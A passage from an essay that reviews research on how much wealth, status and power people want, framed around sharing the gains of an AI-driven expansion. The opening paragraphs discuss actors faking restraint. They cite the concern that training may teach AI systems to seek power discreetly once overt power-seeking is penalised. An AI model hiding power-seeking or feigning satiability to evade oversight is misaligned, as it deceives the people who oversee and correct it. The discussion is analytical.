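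Naming a sufficient amount is the easiest test to fake, since it takes only words. An actor can also appear to slow down by moving its efforts somewhere less visible. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that if developers penalise the power-seeking they notice during training, they may reward AI systems for seeking power discreetly. Regulators and rival states could create the same incentive. An actor can also disguise unused reserves by inventing a use for them, or accept strict limits on something it no longer needs.

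Limits that require a sacrifice are harder to fake, but a large enough future prize can make the sacrifice worthwhile even for a deceptive actor. Suppose that an actor with linear utility expects the winner to end up with 1,000 times what the actor owns today. If looking harmless raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, the deception is worth ten times everything it now has, so even a limit that required giving up all of its current resources would not expose it. To do so, a limit would have to reduce its chance of winning by more than the deception increased it, for example by giving others a lasting ability to stop it.

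A weak actor's good behaviour is also poor evidence of how it would behave if it became strong. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades and cooperates only as long as doing so gets it more than force would. An actor that accepts a share because it would lose a fight may pass the third test without being satiable. Restraint is much better evidence when the actor could have taken more and expected to get away with it.

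Satiable actors have reasons to mislead as well. One that would settle for 5% may demand 40% to get a better bargain, or try to deter attackers by claiming it will never settle. Bostrom suggests that an AI agent that can change its own goals and let others inspect them could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and prove that it had done so. People, companies and governments can't show their goals this way, so others have to rely on limits they can observe and enforce.

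An actor can also pass every test in good faith and still be wrong about its own preferences, if it has a linear motive too weak to affect its choices today. If greater wealth later strengthened that motive, any limits the actor had accepted would have to hold even though it now wanted to escape them.

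## How much people want for themselves

Most people want money mainly to live well. If a certain amount is enough for that, a guaranteed share could cover it and remove private comfort as a reason to fight over the rest. Researchers have looked for this amount by asking people to name it and by checking whether the rich are happier than everyone else.

### The price of an ideal life

Economics textbooks commonly teach that human wants are unlimited. Bain and Bongiorno (2022) tested this in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*. They asked 7,860 people, in 42 community samples on six continents, to imagine an "absolutely ideal life" and choose how much money they would want in it.

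People might name a modest sum only because they associate great wealth with long hours, risk or crime, so Bain and Bongiorno presented the choice as a hypothetical lottery. The prizes started at $10,000 and rose tenfold at each step to $100 billion, enough to make the winner the richest person in the world at the time (Bain 2022, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*). The chance of winning was the same for every prize.

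In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. In India and Russia, most chose $1 million or less. The proportion who wanted the full $100 billion ranged from 8% to 39% across countries, and Bain puts it at under 25% overall in a later essay, *Is modern economics built on a lie?*

People who chose the top prize tended to be younger, live in cities, and value power, success and independence. Gender, education and social class made little difference. The choice was more common in countries where people accept inequality more readily and put more weight on group life. Almost 40% of the Indonesian sample chose the top prize, compared with fewer than 20% of the UK sample. A University of Exeter press release notes that China doesn't fit the pattern, because few people there had unlimited wants.

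Even $10 million each would be affordable in the futures that Drexler and Bostrom's group imagine. For 8 billion people, that comes to $80,000 trillion, which is about 80 times Levy's figure for all the wealth in the world. If that wealth grew a thousandfold, the payments would take 8% of it.

Choosing the top prize is weaker evidence of resource-hungry preferences than it seems. The largest prize was as easy to win as the smallest, so anyone who prefers more money to less, however slightly, should have chosen it, even a person with γ = 2, who would be content with a tiny share of a richer world. Others may have been thinking of good causes, since people who chose $100 billion were more likely than others to say they would use the money to help people. But they ranked helping others no higher among their values than anyone else did, so they may have given the charitable answer partly to justify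 asking for so much.

The modest answers are puzzling too. A winner of $100 billion could keep $10 million and give away the rest, so anyone who chose $10 million was turning down money they could have given away. Some may have feared what a huge fortune would do to their lives, or wanted to seem modest, and no real money was at stake. The question also concerned only the person's own life, so a religious person who chose $10 million to live on might still want a thousand times as much for their church.

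A minority with unlimited wants could still be a majority among leaders. Suppose 20% of people have such wants, and each of them is five times as likely as anyone else to run a major company. They would then run about 56% of major companies. The factor of five is invented, but people who value power and success probably seek such positions more often.

### Whether wants grow with income

A sum that seems ideal to people who have never had it may seem small once they have it. The economist Richard Easterlin argued that wants rise along with income, so the gap between what people have and what they want never closes. He used a US survey from 1975 to 1991 that asked people which of ten goods they had and which they wanted. The list included a vacation home, a second car and travel. He concluded that as incomes rose, people kept wanting about two more of these goods than they had.

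In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno (2024) argue that an earlier analysis relied on selective parts of the data, such as people of a certain age in a particular year. Across all 11,865 participants, they found that about a third had no unfulfilled wants, and that people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants.

That result also has a weakness, because richer people already own more of the ten goods, which leaves fewer for them to want, and they may now want things that aren't on the list, such as yachts. Economists who reviewed the paper objected that the list was incomplete. Bain replies that the same objection applies to Easterlin, and that broader questions in the survey avoid the problem. Only about half of the participants said they wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average. The proportion who wanted wealth grew between the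 1970s and the 1990s, which suggests that circumstances affect how much people want.

### Income and happiness

The best-known evidence that money stops mattering comes from a 2010 study by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton. They analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey, which asked US residents whether they had felt emotions such as enjoyment, worry or sadness during much of the previous day. Average happiness rose with income until somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year, then levelled off. The often-quoted threshold of $75,000 is the midpoint of that range.

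*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) found no plateau in happiness as income rose. Killingsworth contacted 33,391 employed US adults on their phones at random moments and collected about 1.7 million answers to the question "How do you feel right now?" Happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same gain, as in Drexler's illustration. The slope was almost the same above $80,000 as below it. Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where Killingsworth works, reports that the pattern held from $10,000 to over $500,000 a year.

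Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to find out why their results differed, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), the three reanalysed the phone data and found a plateau only among the least happy 15% to 20% of people. In this group, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then hardly changed. They suggest that money can't relieve the miseries that remain, such as bereavement or clinical depression.

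Among the happiest people, happiness rose even faster with the logarithm of income above $100,000 than below it. Kahneman and Deaton had missed the continuing rise because their data came from yes-or-no questions. Most people with high incomes already gave the happiest possible answers, so they could not report feeling any better.

Differences in happiness between income levels are small. Median happiness differed by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a fourfold difference in income made less than a third as much difference as having a headache.

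Five points over that range is about 1.2 points for each doubling of income. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in income would add about 12 points, but the trend couldn't continue forever because the scale stops at 100. A straight line on such a scale therefore can't show that utility has no ceiling.

### Happiness among millionaires

*Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) extends the comparison to the very rich. It compares the life satisfaction of 33,269 US adults with that of two wealthy samples, of 49 and 2,129 people. Killingsworth published the paper himself, without peer review.

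Conrad Quilty-Harper reports for Bloomberg that, on a seven-point scale, people earning $15,000 to $30,000 a year averaged just above 4, those earning around $100,000 about 4.6, and the wealthy between 5.5 and 6. The gap between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners. Killingsworth calculates that the wealthy group's average was about 58% of the way from the low-income average to the top of the scale.

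The 2,129 wealthy people are almost certainly the first of two samples in *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018). The sample size is the same, the question is nearly the same, and Quilty-Harper traces Killingsworth's data to a 2018 study of millionaires in 17 countries, which matches this paper. The other 49 people came from a 1985 study of the *Forbes* list of the wealthiest Americans.

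Everyone in Donnelly and colleagues' first sample had a net worth of at least $1.5 million. Within that group, satisfaction varied very little with wealth.

| Net worth | People | Average life satisfaction, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million to $2.9 million | 1,035 | 5.79 |
| $3 million to $7.9 million | 601 | 5.81 |
| $8 million to $14.9 million | 247 | 5.97 |
| $15 million or more | 246 | 5.84 |

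Donnelly and colleagues adjusted for age, country and other characteristics and found that people with $8 million to $14.9 million were significantly more satisfied than those in the lowest wealth band. For people with $15 million or more, the difference was only marginally significant. Country of residence accounted for about 12% of the variation in satisfaction, and net worth for almost none.

Both findings can be true, because Killingsworth compares millionaires with everyone else, while Donnelly and colleagues compare them with one another. Millionaires may be much more satisfied than people on middle incomes even if further millions add little to their satisfaction.

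However, the two sets of figures don't fit easily on one logarithmic line. In Killingsworth's data, people earning about $100,000 were roughly half a point more satisfied than those earning about $22,000, a difference of a little over two doublings of income. Millionaires in the top band had at least five times the wealth of those in the bottom band, also more than two doublings, but were only 0.05 points more satisfied. The comparison is rough because income and wealth are different measures, but it suggests that satisfaction levels off somewhere in the low millions.

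The millionaires averaged 5.8, compared with 4.6 for Killingsworth's participants who earned around $100,000, even though the millionaires' median income was only $100,000 to $149,999 and a third of them earned less than $50,000. Savings may give people a security that a salary doesn't. Differences between the surveys may also account for part of the gap between the wealthy and everyone else. Three quarters of the millionaires lived outside the United States, some had retired, and they answered by choosing one of seven options instead of marking a continuous scale. Happier people may also be better at getting rich, so none of these comparisons shows how much happier money would make a given person.

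Donnelly and colleagues' second sample was 2,026 people with at least $1 million. Those with $10 million or more rated their happiness at 8.03 out of 10, against 7.81 for those with less than $2 million. The groups in between were no happier than the least wealthy group.

The survey asked everyone who had scored below 10 how much more wealth would raise their happiness by one point. About 37% said that no increase would change it, 22% said double, 18% said half as much again, and 15% said five or ten times as much. Donnelly and colleagues point out that the "no increase" answer could come from someone who is content with what they have or from someone who thinks no realistic sum would help. Those who had scored 8 or less and thought more wealth could help also said how much they would need to reach 10. The most common answer, chosen by 27%, was ten times their current wealth.

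People with over $10 million asked for about the same multiples of their wealth as people with $1 million, so they wanted about ten times as many dollars for the same improvement. This fits Easterlin's claim that wants grow with what people have, at least among those who thought more money would help.

### Why people may fight for more than they need

The millionaires also seem to have expected too much from money. Nearly half thought they would need no more than double their wealth to be a full point happier. But the richest group, with at least five times the wealth of the poorest, was only 0.22 points happier. People compete for what they expect to enjoy, so they may try almost as hard to get richer even when their happiness has leveled off.

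Many people don't want the greatest possible happiness. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* describes a study of 13,000 people in 49 countries (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Only about 15% named the maximum life satisfaction as their ideal. About a quarter were below the maximum but didn't want to be happier. These people might still want a great deal of something else. In Killingsworth's phone study, people's sense of control over their lives statistically accounted for 74% of the link between income and happiness, so some who appear to want money may really want control.

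What people say they would ideally have is also a poor guide to what they will fight for, because they may fight hardest to keep what they already have. For example, a farmer who has never wanted a second farm may risk everything to defend the one they own.

Bain and Bongiorno's lottery also didn't measure how much risk people would take for a larger prize, since the odds were always the same. Someone who chose $100 billion might still prefer a certain $10 million to a coin toss between $100 billion and nothing. That decision is much closer to the choice between a guaranteed share and a gamble.

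### Whether satiation would survive new goods

All this evidence concerns goods that people can already buy or easily imagine. In the talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists would probably find that utility approaches a ceiling as people acquire more horses. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than someone with any number of horses and nothing else, because horses can't replace modern medicine. A new good can therefore raise the ceiling, unless it only duplicates what people could already buy, as a double-sized loaf duplicates two ordinary loaves.

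In Trammell's model, each good has its own ceiling, and total utility is the sum over all goods. Suppose there are N goods at equal prices, and a person with resources C spends the same amount on each. With γ = 2, total utility is

U = N × (1 − N/C)

This holds if the person is rich enough to want some of every good. As C grows, utility approaches N, the number of distinct goods, so doubling N doubles the limit.

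Whether a small share would still satisfy people depends on how the range of goods grows compared with resources. The table applies the model to a person who could own a thousandth of a world worth 1,000,000.

| Number of distinct goods | Value of a thousandth, as a share of the value of the whole |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% |

In the last case, the person does best by buying about 500 of the 100,000 goods. They want only a limited amount of each good, but their preferences as a whole are resource-hungry.

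New goods could also delay when rich people turn to altruism or other causes. Trammell argues that standard models overstate how much growth will shift people's spending from consumption to other things (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution, *Growth models and new goods*, 2023).

Trammell finds some support for his model in how people save and invest. They accept much lower returns to avoid risk, as if extra money would soon be worth little to them, but they also save for a future when they expect to be richer. The prospect of new goods would make such saving sensible. He doesn't claim this is the main explanation, and habit or competition with neighbours could produce the same pattern. The evidence for the pattern is mixed, because Elminejad and colleagues' corrected estimate for economics suggests the opposite, that people mind risk less than they mind shifting spending between years.

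The model also assumes that every good costs the same. Films, software and medical knowledge cost little to copy, so they can raise everyone's ceiling without making a small share of resources inadequate. Satiation is less likely with goods that use up resources in proportion to how much of them people want.

A person can want a very long life without wanting unlimited resources. If each of 8 billion people spent $1 million a year, the total would be $8 quadrillion a year, at most about a tenth of world output after a thousandfold expansion. They could live for 10,000 years without raising the annual cost. But someone who wanted to live as long as physically possible would have reason to stockpile energy and matter, because every addition could extend their life.

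At present, most people seem to have modest ideals for their own lives. *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?* reports two surveys, of 2,392 and 6,239 people, about ideal levels of several good things. According to a summary from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, people on average wanted to live to 90, and even with a magic pill that guaranteed eternal youth, the median ideal was only 120. For happiness, freedom and other personal goods, typical ideals were 70% to 80% of the maximum, the Association for Psychological Science reports in *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life*. These answers were hypothetical, and people might choose to live longer if they could really take the pill and were still healthy at 119.

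Copies of oneself are a harder case because each would need its own resources. Someone who values every copy as much as the last, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, could use any amount of resources. Others might want just one copy as insurance against death, or only a few, as most people do with children. Nobody can buy a copy today, so current behavior is weak evidence of which attitude would be common.

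A person with an ordinary mind can have only so many new experiences, because a day has only 24 hours and people can attend to only a little at once. If people could enlarge their minds or speed them up, that limit would weaken, and they might keep wanting more computing power as long as they could buy it.

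## Wanting more than others have

Someone who wants to live well may be content with a small share of a very rich world, but someone who wants to live better than a rival may not be, because the rival's share matters too. John Maynard Keynes separated these two kinds of want in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), an essay about life a century later. He expected the standard of living in "progressive countries" to rise four- to eightfold by then, enough to bring within reach people's "absolute" needs, which they feel whatever others have. People feel "relative" needs only if satisfying those needs lifts them above others. Keynes thought relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general level of wealth.

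The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term *positional good* in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for something whose value to its owner depends on having more of it, or a better version, than others have. Even if economic growth doubles the size of every house on a street, not every family can have the largest one.

### Why growth does not help with rank

Let x be what a person has and m the average of what others have. If the person cares only about the ratio x/m, making everyone a thousand times richer leaves them no more satisfied, because 1,000x/(1,000m) = x/m.

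A person who wants only to have more than a rival could be content with a lead of one euro. But two rivals who each want this can't both be ahead, however rich they are, so a guaranteed share can satisfy at most one of them.

Most people presumably care about both what they have and how it compares. One simple formula for this uses a weight w, between 0 and 1, for relative standing:

U = (1 − w) × ln x + w × ln(x/m)

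Drexler's two actors again each hold 1 today and choose between an equal division and an attempt to seize 90%, but now a failed attempt destroys the expansion and leaves each with 1. The table shows how likely success must be for the attempt to be worthwhile, where m is the rival's holding.

| Weight on relative standing | World grows 1,000 times | World grows 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 96% |
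| 0.5 | 71% | 83% |
| 1 | Any chance at all | Any chance at all |

The actor in the last row is already level with its rival, so it gains nothing from an equal division. It also loses nothing if the expansion is ruined, so Drexler's warning that a war could destroy the new wealth gives it no reason to be cautious. It would be more careful if failure left it behind its rival. If the loser ended up with 10%, the actor would need a 50% chance of success, however much wealth grew. An actor that gives some weight to its own holding becomes more cautious as the world gets richer, but more slowly than Drexler's example implies.

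### What people choose

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) measured such preferences by asking people to choose between two worlds. In one, they had more of some good than everyone else. In the other, everybody had more of it, but they had less than the rest. According to extracts in the blog post *Mea Culpa*, people were most positional about attractiveness and intelligence, and least about vacation time. In Solnick and Hemenway's 2005 survey, health and safety were among the least positional matters. Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, repeated the exercise in France with mostly consistent results.

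Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, put similar questions to 1,552 people in Germany. The income question asked people to choose between earning €3,000 a month while others earned €2,000, and earning €4,000 while others earned €6,000, with the same prices in both cases. About 33% chose the smaller income that was higher than other people's. For leisure, 25% chose the relative advantage, and for debt, 16% did. A child's IQ was the only item on which more people chose the relative advantage than the absolute one.

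People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose the relative advantage in income, which suggests that the question measures what it is meant to. People satisfied with their income also chose the relative advantage somewhat more often, though this result was significant only in the analysis with the most controls. Behringer and colleagues suspect that material need leads some people to take the larger sum instead. If so, abundance could make concern about relative income more common, because fewer people would need the money.

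Respect seems to be more competitive than income. In *Striving for superiority*, Anderson and Hildreth (2016) defined status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person. They asked 715 people, recruited online, to imagine a seven-point status scale and choose between two situations. In the first, the respondent had 5 points and others averaged 6. In the second, others averaged 4, and the respondent's own status varied between versions of the question, of which each person saw only one.

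| Own status in the second situation | Weight on relative standing above which it is the better choice | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 0 | 75% |
| 4.50 | 0.26 | 64% |
| 4.08 | 0.50 | 53% |
| 3.67 | 0.76 | 44% |
| 3.33 | 1.00 | 27% |

Anderson and Hildreth estimate an average weight of 0.52, but the last row is a reason not to rely on that number too heavily. Having 3.33 points against 4 gives a person the same ratio as 5 against 6 but less status in absolute terms. Even someone who cared only about the ratio had no reason to choose it, yet more than a quarter did. Some may have looked at the gap in points, which is smaller, and some may have answered carelessly.

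The German income question has the same threshold as the second row, 0.26. At that threshold, 64% preferred relative standing in respect and 33% preferred it in income. The comparison is rough because the surveys took place in different countries and the German one allowed people to say they had no preference. But it suggests that many people who would accept a smaller income than their neighbours would not accept less respect.

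Anderson and Hildreth also ran an experiment with 226 students in groups of five. Each student rated the others based on invented personality scores, then received an invented status rating, either 4 or 6 out of 7, along with the average for the rest of the group, also 4 or 6. Students reported higher well-being when their own status was high, which accounted for about 7% of the variation, and when others' status was low, which accounted for about 6%. Those who had a 6 felt better if the others had a 4 than if everyone had a 6, although the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). Students felt no better when everyone had a 6 than when everyone had a 4.

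Anderson and Hildreth conclude from that last result that the students cared only about relative status. But the students may have wanted to lead more than they wanted to be admired. The researchers had told them that the ratings would decide who led the group in a later exercise. If everyone has the same rating, each has the same chance of leading, whether the rating is 4 or 6.

### Evidence from neighbours and athletes

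People's choices in a questionnaire may differ from what affects them in life. In *Neighbors as Negatives*, Luttmer (2005) matched several years of individuals' answers about their well-being to average earnings where they lived. People with the same income were less happy where their neighbours earned more.

Envy is only one possible reason for wanting more than others have. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) lists several ways in which other people's income can matter. Their income pays for public goods, raises the cost of living and changes what people expect to earn. It can also affect people directly, through comparison or concern for others. Using US data from Gallup, the study found that well-being was higher where people in the same ZIP code were richer, but lower where the wider metropolitan area was richer. If comparison were the only cause, one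 would expect the nearest neighbours' income to lower well-being the most. Housing prices may explain part of what looks like envy.

Evidence from professional sport is closer to the situation of people with known rivals. *The Power of Positional Concerns* (2008) found that players with below-average salaries performed worse as the gap grew. The effect was stronger among more integrated players and in high-performing teams. However, clubs may pay less to players they expect to decline, which could explain some of the link.

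### Whether status feeds the wish for more

The available studies suggest that people with high standing want more of it than others do. *The more you have, the more you want?* (Wang, Jetten and Steffens, 2020) reports two cross-national studies in which people of higher social class had a stronger desire for wealth and status. It also reports two experiments that changed how people perceived their own class, in which those led to feel upper-class expressed the stronger desire. This helps rule out the explanation that ambitious people simply end up in higher classes.

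Their explanation, in a summary for SPSP, is that people with wealth use it to define who they are, then seek more of it to support their sense of worth. Anderson, Hildreth and Sharps (2020) claim a similar effect for status in *The Possession of High Status Strengthens the Status Motive*. Christian Jordan and Nikhila Mahadevan studied narcissism as a possible link between having status and seeking more. According to PsyPost, their work suggests that status increases narcissism, which in turn increases the pursuit of status.

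This seems to conflict with Bain and Bongiorno's finding that people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants. But that finding concerned a list of ordinary goods, and the rich may still have reasons to be richer than someone else. Neither result comes from people at the very top, and feeling upper-class during an experiment only weakly resembles owning a company worth billions.

### Standing as an end and as a means

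In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom distinguishes between valuing one's standing for itself and valuing it for the advantages it brings. For example, one student may want to be admired, while another wants to lead an exercise.

Having more than others has often brought serious advantages. The economist Frank (2005) points out that even in the worst famines of early human societies there was some food, and that those with relatively more got fed while others often starved. Natural selection would therefore have favoured people who cared about how much they had compared with others. *Are Positional Externalities Different?* argues that today, too, one person's gain in position often imposes large economic costs on others, as well as hurt feelings.

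Growth removes some of these advantages, since nobody needs to outrank a neighbour to eat when there is plenty for all. But outbidding others remains an advantage for things that can't be multiplied, such as a particular stretch of coast or an original painting, because the highest bidder still gets them even if everyone's wealth grows a thousandfold.

The desire for status would not necessarily fade along with the advantage that produced it. *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?*, a 2015 review, found that people's self-esteem and their mental and physical health appear to depend on the status others grant them. It treats status as distinct from power and financial success, so someone could be safe, rich and free and still feel a lack of status.

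### Three replies

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler replies that the rich can keep their lead while everyone lives well. This works only if those who are behind don't give too much weight to relative standing. Suppose someone is level with a rival today and would get 10% of a world a thousand times richer, while the rival gets 90%. By the formula above, this person would be better off than today if their weight on relative standing is below about 0.71. With growth of only 50%, the same division would leave them worse off at any weight. Abundance therefore widens the range of people who can accept being behind, and Drexler's reply probably works for most people where income is concerned.

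However, a lasting gap might itself change what people want. *Economic inequality fuels desire for wealth and status, reveals global study* (Lubag, 2024) describes research in which greater inequality went with stronger desires for wealth and status in every social class. The reason was self-improvement among the less affluent and social comparison among the affluent.

Another reply is that a society can hold many contests, so that more people win one. In a group of ten, a single contest has one winner, but with ten contests about 65% of the group win at least one, if everyone has an equal and independent chance in each. People seem to move between contests. According to *Consumers challenged by high status peers make a 'status pivot'*, people who compare badly with successful friends and colleagues prefer to turn to another area where they can do better than those peers.

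Contests also differ in how many resources they use. Competing for a chess title takes few, while competing to own the most starships could take any amount. Keynes expected esteem to shift toward the less resource-intensive kind. He thought that once accumulating wealth no longer mattered much to society, some people would still pursue it, but the rest would no longer feel obliged to applaud them. Such a shift helps only people who want standing for its own sake. A chess title would not help someone who needed to outbid a rival for land on the coast.

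The remaining reply is that most people compare themselves with a small circle, so they hardly care who owns the distant galaxies. *Money and Success*, a survey study of family background, found that people cared most about their position relative to friends, less about parents and least about siblings. The circle can also be made up of direct competitors. Christiansen (2026) reports in *The fear of being abandoned* that Tobias Otterbring and two colleagues studied over 4,000 people in five countries and found that competition with others of the same sex explained the pursuit of status at least as well as materialism did. The stakes in such circles are usually small. The University of Vermont sums up a later survey by Solnick with the phrase "just ahead of the Joneses", and it takes little money to be just ahead of a neighbour.

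### Rivals at the very top

For a few people, the small circle consists of the other contenders for the largest fortunes or the leading AI company, and getting even slightly ahead of them takes enormous resources. The reply about small circles fails for these people, because comparing themselves with so few others makes their preferences harder to satisfy. They can also see where they stand in rankings of the world's richest people. States that compare their power with one another face the same difficulty, and their safety is also at stake.

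Drexler's reply is also much weaker here, because people who already have everything they want for themselves have little to lose. Suppose a person values their own consumption x at 1 − 1/x, the bounded shape with γ = 2, and also has a faint wish to be ahead of one rival, worth 0.01 × ln(x/y), where y is what the rival has. Two such people, each with an ordinary wealth of 1, are offered an equal division of a thousandfold expansion. As before, either could try for 90%, and a failed attempt would leave both where they started. Each would need a 98% chance of success to try. If the same two people start with 1,000 each, a chance of about 4% is enough, because failure would return them to a life that is already almost as good as it can be.

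More ways to compete for status could still help at the top. A founder who wants to be remembered might give up the race in AI for a reputation in science or philanthropy, provided the people whose opinion matters to them value it as highly as success in AI. Someone who already leads in the most admired field of the day probably has fewer such alternatives.

One advantage of having few rivals is that they can bargain directly and check whether the others keep to the terms. They could agree, for instance, to let everyone's holdings grow by the same proportion. That would suit whoever is ahead when they sign. The runner-up would become far richer but stay second, and would accept this only if they cared more about wealth than rank.

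## Wanting power and control

An actor who accepts being second in wealth may still refuse to take orders from the leader. Bostrom and colleagues assume that extra power quickly loses its value for most people, who wouldn't stake control of their own life on a 10% chance of controlling ten lives. They therefore favour spreading power widely enough that individuals keep a decent degree of control over their own lives, for example through inalienable rights.

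Most people would probably refuse that gamble, but their refusal doesn't prove that they value each additional amount of power less, because the one life they would be sure of controlling is their own. Suppose someone values control of their own life at 10 and control of each other person's life at 1, however many people they already control. The safe option is worth 10 to them, while the gamble is worth only 1.9, even if their own life is among the ten. They would refuse the gamble even though they value power over the millionth stranger as much as power over the first. A better test would let people keep control of their own lives either way, and offer them a choice between certain power over one other person and a 10% chance of power over ten others.

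Someone who wants "power" may want any of the following:

- *Control over one's own life* is the ability to decide what happens to oneself.
- *Freedom from others' influence* means that nobody else interferes.
- *Influence over others* is the ability to decide what happens to them.

*Preferences for Power* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2019) illustrates the difference between control and freedom with a person whose pay depends on chance. The person has no control over the pay, but nobody interferes with it either. A business owner usually has all three kinds of power, so founders who fight for control of an AI company could want any of them.

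### What people pay to stay in charge

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) measured how much money people give up to keep control of a decision. Its 504 participants were mainly students in Zurich. In each round, a principal and an agent had to settle on one of 36 cards. One card lay face up and paid each of them 10 points. Among the 35 face-down cards, one was best for the principal, another was best for the agent, and the rest paid nothing. Both players could spend points to improve their chances of finding out what every card was worth. The principal started with the right to choose the card but could give that right to the agent, who would then have more reason to spend points on finding out.

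In two versions of the game, the agent's favourite card paid the principal 35 points, compared with 40 from the principal's own favourite. A principal who cared only about money should always have handed over the right to choose, but principals did so in 35.5% of rounds in one version and 42.7% in the other. Those who gave up the choice earned about 30% and 45% more than those who kept it. In theory, the gains should have been only about 3% and 10%. They were larger partly because principals who stayed in charge spent too much on searching, while many agents with no say didn't search at all.

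Most of these principals weren't misjudging the agents. By their own estimates of how hard the agents would search, they could have expected to earn more by handing over the right in 68% of the cases where they kept it in one version and 92% in the other. Practice helped somewhat, but in a 50-round game with a larger reward for delegating, principals still handed over the right in only about 57% of the last 25 rounds.

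People seem to keep control partly because they dislike being overruled. Some principals delegated the decision, found their own best card and then saw the agent pick a different one. They were less likely to delegate in the next round than principals who had found nothing, although the agent's card paid both groups the same. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people keep control to avoid regretting that they gave it up. Someone could have this motive without enjoying giving orders.

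In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) developed a method to separate the value of a decision right from the value of what it earns, and found that a large majority of participants valued the right beyond its earnings. But they acknowledge that their design can't show whether people wanted to affect someone else's pay or disliked having someone else affect theirs.

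*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) came closer to isolating the desire to control one's own pay. In its quiz experiment, participants bet either that they would answer a question correctly or that a partner would answer a different one correctly. They also estimated their own and their partner's chances of answering correctly. To earn as much as possible by their own estimates, they should have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings from the bets to stay in control.

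Overconfidence can look like a wish for control, so participants' estimates are needed to tell the two apart. In an earlier draft of *The Control Premium*, participants bet on themselves 20% more often than they would have if they had estimated accurately and maximised their earnings. Overconfidence explained some of the excess, but 34% of it could be explained only by a wish for control.

In *Decision Rights*, Neri and Rommeswinkel measured how much people value freedom of choice, power over others and protection from interference. They found that most participants valued decision rights because they didn't want others to interfere in their affairs, and that this explained their behaviour better than a desire for freedom of choice or power did.

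*Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026) studied choices that brought no practical benefit to the person making them. A majority still preferred to make the choice themselves, but a substantial minority preferred not to. *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (Freundt and Herz) found that the preference for choosing was widespread in nine countries, though its strength varied greatly between them.

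### What people pay for influence alone

Pikulina and Tergiman tested whether people want influence over others for its own sake by removing every other reason for wanting it. Each of 288 undergraduates at Pennsylvania State University could accept $12.30 for themselves and $12.30 for an anonymous partner, or pay up to $2 for the right to set the partner's pay anywhere between $0 and $16.30.

A generous participant might pay for the right to decide just to give the partner more, so the second part of the experiment offered the same outcomes without that right. For example, a participant who had paid $1, kept $11.30 and given the partner $16.30 now chose between that result and $12.30 each. Someone who had paid out of generosity should choose the same result again, while someone who had wanted the right itself should choose $12.30 each, because paying no longer bought that right.

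About 28% of participants behaved as if they wanted power alone. They gave up more than 10% of their potential pay for the right to decide, but nothing for the same outcomes without that right. Another group, about 8%, wanted power and also cared about what their partner received. Almost all the participants who cared about their partner's pay always gave their partner the maximum, while those who wanted only power gave amounts across nearly the whole range.

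In *Who wants Power?*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) ran a different test online with 1,800 people in Germany, Mexico, Poland, Portugal, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each participant, they first looked for two ways of dividing money between two strangers that the participant considered equally good. The participant then said how much they would pay to choose between these divisions rather than let someone else choose. Because the participant liked both divisions equally, would earn the same from either and chose in private, any payment would be for the power to decide.

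The method identified two equally good divisions for 1,514 people, who responded as follows.

| Attitude to deciding for the strangers | Share of people | Average price, as a share of their money in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to decide | 41.4% | 8.2% |
| Paid nothing either way | 39.8% | 0% |
| Paid to avoid deciding | 18.8% | 4.7% |

The desire for influence is therefore common but usually mild, and nearly three fifths of these people wouldn't pay anything for it. Neither experiment shows how quickly the desire fades as power grows, because neither varied the number of people under a participant's control. Someone who would pay 8% to decide for two strangers might lose interest by the tenth, or might want control over far more people.

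### Whether independence is enough

If people seek power mainly to escape other people's power, a guarantee of independence could satisfy them. *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (Lammers, Stoker and colleagues, 2016) tested this idea in nine studies in Europe, the United States and India. People who felt that power gave them autonomy, meaning freedom from others' influence, wanted power more. Feeling that it gave them influence over others made no such difference. Gaining autonomy, but not influence, also satisfied the desire for power.

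Earlier research by Ena Inesi and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They suspected that power and choice both serve a need for personal control. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control*, they found that people who lack power are eager for choice, and that people with plenty of choice seek power less. Having many real options might therefore reduce the demand for high office.

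These results are compatible with the finding that many people pay for influence alone. Most people may seek power mainly for autonomy, even if a minority also enjoys deciding for others. For the majority, the wish for power is probably mostly satiable, and everyone can have autonomy at once, since one person's control over their own life needn't reduce anyone else's.

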